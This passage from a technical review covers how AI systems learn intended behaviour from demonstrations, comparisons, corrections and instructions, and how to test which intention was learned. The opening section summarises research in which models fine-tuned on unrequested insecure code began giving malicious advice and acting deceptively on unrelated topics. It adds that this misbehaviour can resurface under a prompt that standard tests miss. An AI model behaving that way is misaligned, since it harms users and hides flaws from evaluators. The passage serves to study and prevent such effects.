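Examples can also affect a model's behavior far beyond their subject. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, and the models began to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

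The insecure examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". A request for teaching material makes the second reading much less plausible, even though the code stays the same. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got a similar effect by placing a one-line instruction to be a malicious assistant before every training example and removing it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but misbehaved far less on other subjects. A more specific line about subtle errors in the code also worked, while a nearly identical line that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

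Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training has less need to change the model in general. One written sentence can therefore limit what the model learns from examples, just as the documents about cheese extended it. But the wider misbehaviour can return if someone later tells the model that it writes insecure code, and tests that never use such a prompt will miss it.

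The effect also varies widely between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. The paper also notes that requests for teaching material reduce the effect in some experiments without removing it.

A study from August 2026 found a way to predict where the misbehaviour will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran each model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal state $h(p)$ for every test prompt $p$. They compared this with $\bar h$, the average state for the harmful training data:

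$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\big(h(p), \bar h\big).$$

The distance $d$ is 0 when the two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each network that predicted best. Predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

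Format is part of this closeness, so the same bad examples can produce quite different models depending on the form in which people supply them. The researchers rewrote the same harmful content as either advice or computer code. Models trained on the code gave 52.5% fewer misaligned answers on average than those trained on the advice, probably because the test questions were ordinary conversation.

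Li, Dai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character. When they told models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, harmfulness had no consistent relation to a request's distance from the training data. But distance alone doesn't explain why one added line stopped the spread and a nearly identical line didn't. How the model interprets the examples probably affects how much it changes, while a request's closeness to the training data affects where the change shows. Designers can calculate the distance with little computation before any training and use it to decide which of the expected requests to test first.

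### Deciding what to write

Examples are the simplest choice when users' requests will be similar to those in the training data and the desired answer is easy to write. The model copies the examples' incidental features as well as their content, so both need equal care. Comparisons are better for qualities that people recognize more easily than they produce. The losing answers should match the winners in length, format and tone, so that these features don't predict which answer wins.

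Written reasons are most useful when good examples fit several intentions that will call for different behavior in later situations. For the medical assistant, the reason "I mention the doubt because the trials disagree" shows when to express doubt, whereas a cautious answer alone could also teach it to sound cautious about everything. Reasons should name the feature that determines the answer and be true of the answer they accompany. If another model writes the reasons, the training data should include some of the trained model's own writing from the start.

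Good conduct can also generalize without written reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. If a designer can reliably score the intended trait across varied situations, that variety may rule out many of the misreadings that a written reason would.

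## Combining channels and testing which intention was learned

Like a written reason given to a language model alongside examples, a second channel of guidance helps only if it settles something the first leaves open. If every large box in a robot's demonstrations is red, comparisons of clips from the same table can't show whether size or colour matters. Telling the robot that "colour doesn't matter" would resolve this, as would a few comparisons between a large blue box and a small red one.

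Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a way to state this exactly. They treat a channel as a function $f$ that turns a reward $R$ into the data a person with that reward would produce. Two rewards that produce the same data stay tied, however much data the person gives. A second channel $g$ therefore reduces the ambiguity only if, for some pair of rewards,

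$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{but} \quad g(R_1) \neq g(R_2).$$

Some ties are harmless. If the robot will only ever encounter large red boxes and small blue ones, relying on size or colour leads to the same behaviour, so breaking the tie wastes the teacher's time.

The two channels should also make different errors. Suppose each picks the correct box out of two 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right when they agree are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both depend on the same misleading camera angle and always err together, their agreement is right only 80% of the time, but a learner that multiplies the odds will still assign that answer a 94% probability. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives an example of a better pairing. A person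 who can't reach across a table will give demonstrations that all stop short, but can still compare two paths that reach the far side.

### When two channels disagree

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that multiplying the evidence also goes wrong when the channels conflict. If the learner has misread at least one channel, it may assign every reward a very low probability, and the combined estimate is likely to be meaningless.

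In one example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant can book four flights for Alice: \$1 and 9 hours, \$2 and 5 hours, \$6 and 2 hours, or \$9 and 1 hour. Alice asked for the shortest flight, so the assistant infers that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar. Her past bookings suggest the reverse. The first weighting leads to the \$9 flight and the second to the \$1 flight, but averaging them leads to the \$2 flight, which neither channel supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend treating every trade-off between the two weightings as possible and asking Alice before booking.

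This caution means the robot can do less without asking, because it considers many rewards possible. Both channels can also favour the same wrong behaviour, and a method that relies on their agreement will then keep it.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, start with demonstrations, which leave the robot with a range of possible reward weights $w$. The robot then chooses the pair of clips $Q$ that maximizes

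$$H(\text{answer} \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w, Q)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure a person with known weights would be, averaged over the possible weights. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour scores badly, because the person would be guessing too. Asking the person to choose between a large blue box and a small red one scores well if colour and size are among the robot's features.

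They proved that giving the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as giving them last. A demonstration is equally informative at any time, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it. In simulation, the order made little difference, but including a demonstration clearly helped. With one demonstration, 10 comparisons did as well as 30 without any in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a reaching task. Three demonstrations were worse than one in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to give.

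Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five teleoperated demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In new layouts, people judged the robot taught with both channels significantly better. The reward learned from demonstrations alone sometimes put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the obstacle stood closer to the robot than in training, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. But many people struggled with the controls, so the mixed method may have done better partly because it needed fewer demonstrations.

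Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule that the robot should stop asking questions once the best remaining question would burden the person more than its expected information is worth.

### Adding corrections

Mehta and Losey combined demonstrations, corrections and comparisons in one learner. The learner assumes that whatever the person did was better than slightly altered versions of the same movement, and it trains a neural network on these pairs of movements without a list of features. In a simulated cup-carrying task, every version of the learner got six interactions. Two of each kind led to significantly lower regret than six of one kind or three each of two kinds.

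Timing may explain part of this, because the simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot's first attempt, whereas each correction responded to its latest attempt. Fifteen real people also got better results with the three-part mixture than with most of the other methods, but those methods used different learning algorithms, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing.

More feedback can worsen performance if the learner lacks a relevant feature. Mehta and Losey gave the method of Bıyık and colleagues only two of the three features that 500 simulated people cared about. Its performance got worse with each additional comparison because it attributed the answers to the two features it had. When it had all three, it outperformed Mehta and Losey's own method.

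The best order can also vary by task when the robot requests every kind of feedback. In simulations by Anand and Saisubramanian, asking people to demonstrate single actions worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in the task with vases. Combining simple approval with approval plus a severity rating still required many answers, which is unsurprising because the two formats are so similar. Each format did considerably better when paired with corrections.

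Similarly, mixing physically guided and teleoperated demonstrations can't separate size from colour if the boxes are the same in both kinds of demonstration. In simulations by Metz and colleagues, averaging all six feedback types sometimes did worse than using a typical single type.

### Using words to pick out what matters

Reasons attached to comparisons can show a reward model which feature decided the choice, and an instruction can do this for demonstrations. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe a robot's surroundings with 19 numbers, such as the positions of its gripper, a laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds the penalty

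$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the situation $s$ with number $j$ randomly changed. The reward model therefore learns to ignore the numbers marked irrelevant.

When an instruction such as "stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers which object the person steered around. This produced the right instruction 76.4% of the time. On average, the full method needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a reward model that took the instruction as an extra input.

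The penalty worked better than deleting the irrelevant numbers, because the language model made mistakes. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With clarified instructions, it also missed about 12% of the relevant ones. On a real robot arm that two experts had guided by hand, the method reduced regret by 45%. But the 19 numbers already separated the possible causes, which a camera image does not do.

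### Testing for the wrong intention

The first step, before looking at any results, is to list the spurious cues the channel could have introduced. The table gives some starting points.

| Channel | Cues to suspect | Change that exposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical guidance | Teacher's hand, starting pose | Start from a new pose with nobody nearby |
| Teleoperation | Previous command, pauses | Start from a standstill in the middle of the task |
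| Video | Type of hand, side of the table, camera scale | Swap the objects, then mask the gripper |
| Instructions | Viewpoint, an object's usual place | Change the words and the scene separately |
| Comparisons of clips | Speed, clip length, camera angle | Pair a slow success with a fast failure |
| Written answers | Length, format, tone | Give the same content in another style |

Next come the cue-conflict tests. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses four kinds of test image to find out whether a classifier relies on an object or on a texture that usually goes with it. The same four tests work for boxes:

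| Test | If the policy follows size | If it follows colour |
|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue | Takes the large box | Takes the large box |
| Large blue, small red | Takes the large box | Takes the small box |
| Both grey, different sizes | Takes the large box | Shows no preference for size |
| Same size, red and blue | Shows no preference for colour | Takes the red box |

A policy that does well with grey boxes but splits its choices in the conflict test probably uses both features. One that misses both boxes lacks skill, so the designer should record which box the gripper moves toward as well as whether it succeeds. In the bookshelf test in *CUPID*, the original policy succeeded in 44% of trials. The spurious cue is apparent from how it failed, which the success rate doesn't record. In front of the white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally and made the one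 on top fall.

When a reward could have been learned from any of several cues, finding out which one it relies on takes several tests in which the cues conflict. Amin and colleagues trained a reward on packing a paintbrush for an art class, then offered a toothbrush (a similar name), a broomstick (a similar shape) and modelling clay (neither, but an art supply). Packing the toothbrush would suggest that the reward mistakenly relied on the name, while packing the broomstick would suggest that it mistakenly relied on the shape.

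The third step is to swap the instruction, or to remove it in scenes with more than one possible task. After a swap, a robot that does the same thing as before is following the scene, while one that reaches for the named object's usual place is following a memorized movement. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) counts how often a grocery-packing robot packs an item that the instruction didn't name. For one policy, further training reduced this from 3 of 20 trials to 0 of 20. This is encouraging, but a difference this large would arise about 23% of the time even if the policy had not improved.

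For language models, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds an irrelevant cue, such as the header of a programming notebook, to a question and leaves the rest unchanged. It measures

$$\Delta = P(\text{tool call} \mid \text{question with cue}) - P(\text{tool call} \mid \text{question alone}).$$

If the question doesn't need the tool, a positive $\Delta$ means the model has learned a shortcut. A $\Delta$ near zero rules out a shortcut based on that cue, but not shortcuts based on other cues.

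The designer should then test outside the range of the training data, with larger boxes, new positions or different lighting. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) reports that changing the brightness of the images reduced the success rates of two robot policies by 48% and 75%. Here too, the designer can tell whether the drop reflects lost skill or a wrong goal by checking which object the robot heads for.

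If there is a reward model, the last step is to use it to score attempts by the policy trained on it and by a policy known to be good, such as an expert's. If the trained policy scores higher but people judge it worse, the reward model is wrong, as in the task where the spoon went behind the head. If the good policy scores higher, reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The designer can also randomly vary inputs that shouldn't matter, as Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did, and check whether the score changes.

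### An experiment that changes only the channel

These tests can show that a policy learned the wrong intention, but not that the channel caused it. The field lacks an experiment that keeps the task, learner, people and teaching time the same across channels and includes one deliberate confound.

The task could again be to take the larger of two boxes, with the larger one always red in training. Each policy should start as a copy of a network that can already pick up either box, so the teacher only has to convey which box to take. Otherwise, a policy trained on comparisons, which contain no movements to copy, would do badly for lack of skill. The same learner should turn every channel's data into the same kind of reward model. Repeating the experiment with each channel's usual training method would show whether the ranking of channels depends on the method.

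Twenty people would each teach through physical guidance, teleoperation, video, words and comparisons, in ten balanced orders, with a fresh policy and new colours for each channel. The experimenters could ask them to get as much rice as possible across the room in one trip. If the experimenters said "take the larger box", people would just repeat it in the verbal condition. Even with the rice task, some people might tell the robot to take "the red one", because colour is the easiest way to point out the box. Verbal instructions can therefore introduce the spurious cue as well as remove the ambiguity.

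The training scenes don't separate size from colour, so when a policy is taught without words, something else must determine which of the two it uses. If policies trained through the four wordless channels make the same choices in conflict tests, the network's own tendencies probably explain those choices. If the choices differ between channels, something in the recordings must be affecting them, such as the wider grip that a larger box needs.

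### Equal time, equal examples or equal information

Equal teaching time is the best basis for the main comparison, because a designer has to decide how to use a teacher's time. Teaching time should include practice, failed attempts and waiting. The robot's time belongs in a separate count, since physical guidance needs a replay that the teacher doesn't have to attend.

Giving each channel the same number of examples would show how much one example teaches, but examples can carry very different amounts of information. A comparison gives at most one bit, while a demonstration chosen from 1,000 distinguishable paths can give about ten. Matching the channels by information would account for this difference, but measuring information requires a model of how people choose, and that model may be wrong. Bıyık and colleagues came close to matching information when they chose five demonstrations and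 a mixture of one demonstration and 15 comparisons because both brought a simulated learner about equally close to the true reward. Generating each question took about 45 seconds, so the 15 comparisons involved about 11 minutes of waiting alone. Equal amounts of information may also concern different features, since ten bits about the shape of a path may include nothing about colour.

Researchers could use the same data to compare the channels by teaching time and by number of examples if they saved the policy after every ten minutes of teaching and recorded how many examples had been given.

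### How many trials to run

Suppose the policies from one channel take the larger box in a share $p_1$ of conflict trials and those from another in a share $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, each channel needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 80% against 50%, that is $7.85 \times 0.41 / 0.09$, or 36. For 75% against 70%, it is about 1,250. The mixed and physically guided policies of Li and colleagues differed by exactly those 5 percentage points on the glass task, after 20 trials each. With 20 trials, even a gap between 80% and 50% would go undetected almost half the time.

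Comparing five channels with one another takes ten tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by ten to limit false alarms raises 36 trials to 61.

The formula also assumes independent trials, but trials of the same policy tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ trials per policy and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If each of the twenty people's policies gets eight conflict trials and $\rho$ is 0.2, the 160 trials per channel are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, just enough for the ten tests. The whole experiment would need 100 policies and 800 conflict trials. The 0.2 is a guess, so a small pilot should measure it first. Running 160 trials on one policy per channel would take much less work, but the results would mostly reflect one teacher and one training run per channel.

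### Telling bias, noise and ambiguity apart

Researchers can also use this experiment to find out why a channel did badly, by asking the teachers to choose between a large blue box and a small red one after the training data are complete. The invented numbers below show how often the policy or teacher chooses the larger box when each problem occurs alone. Colours vary in the training data for the first two rows, but in the third every larger box is red.

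| Problem (invented results) | Policy, larger box red: 10 → 60 minutes of teaching | Policy, larger box blue: 10 → 60 minutes of teaching | Teacher's own choice, larger box blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: the teacher's hand slips | 70% → 95% | 70% → 95% | 80% |
| Bias: red boxes look bigger on the teacher's screen | 97% → 99% | 40% → 35% | 40% |
| Ambiguity: size and colour always agree | 97% → 99% | 50% → 50%, but 5% to 95% in single runs | 98% |

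Noise affects both colours equally and shrinks with more teaching, so the policy can end up more reliable than its teacher. Bias and ambiguity both give excellent results with red boxes and poor ones with blue, and an extra 50 minutes of teaching doesn't help. The designer can distinguish bias from ambiguity by checking the teacher's own choices. If the teacher makes the same mistake as the policy, the cause is bias, and the designer should change the screen or use another channel. If the teacher chooses correctly, the cause is ambiguity, and the teacher only needs the chance to show the robot a large blue box.
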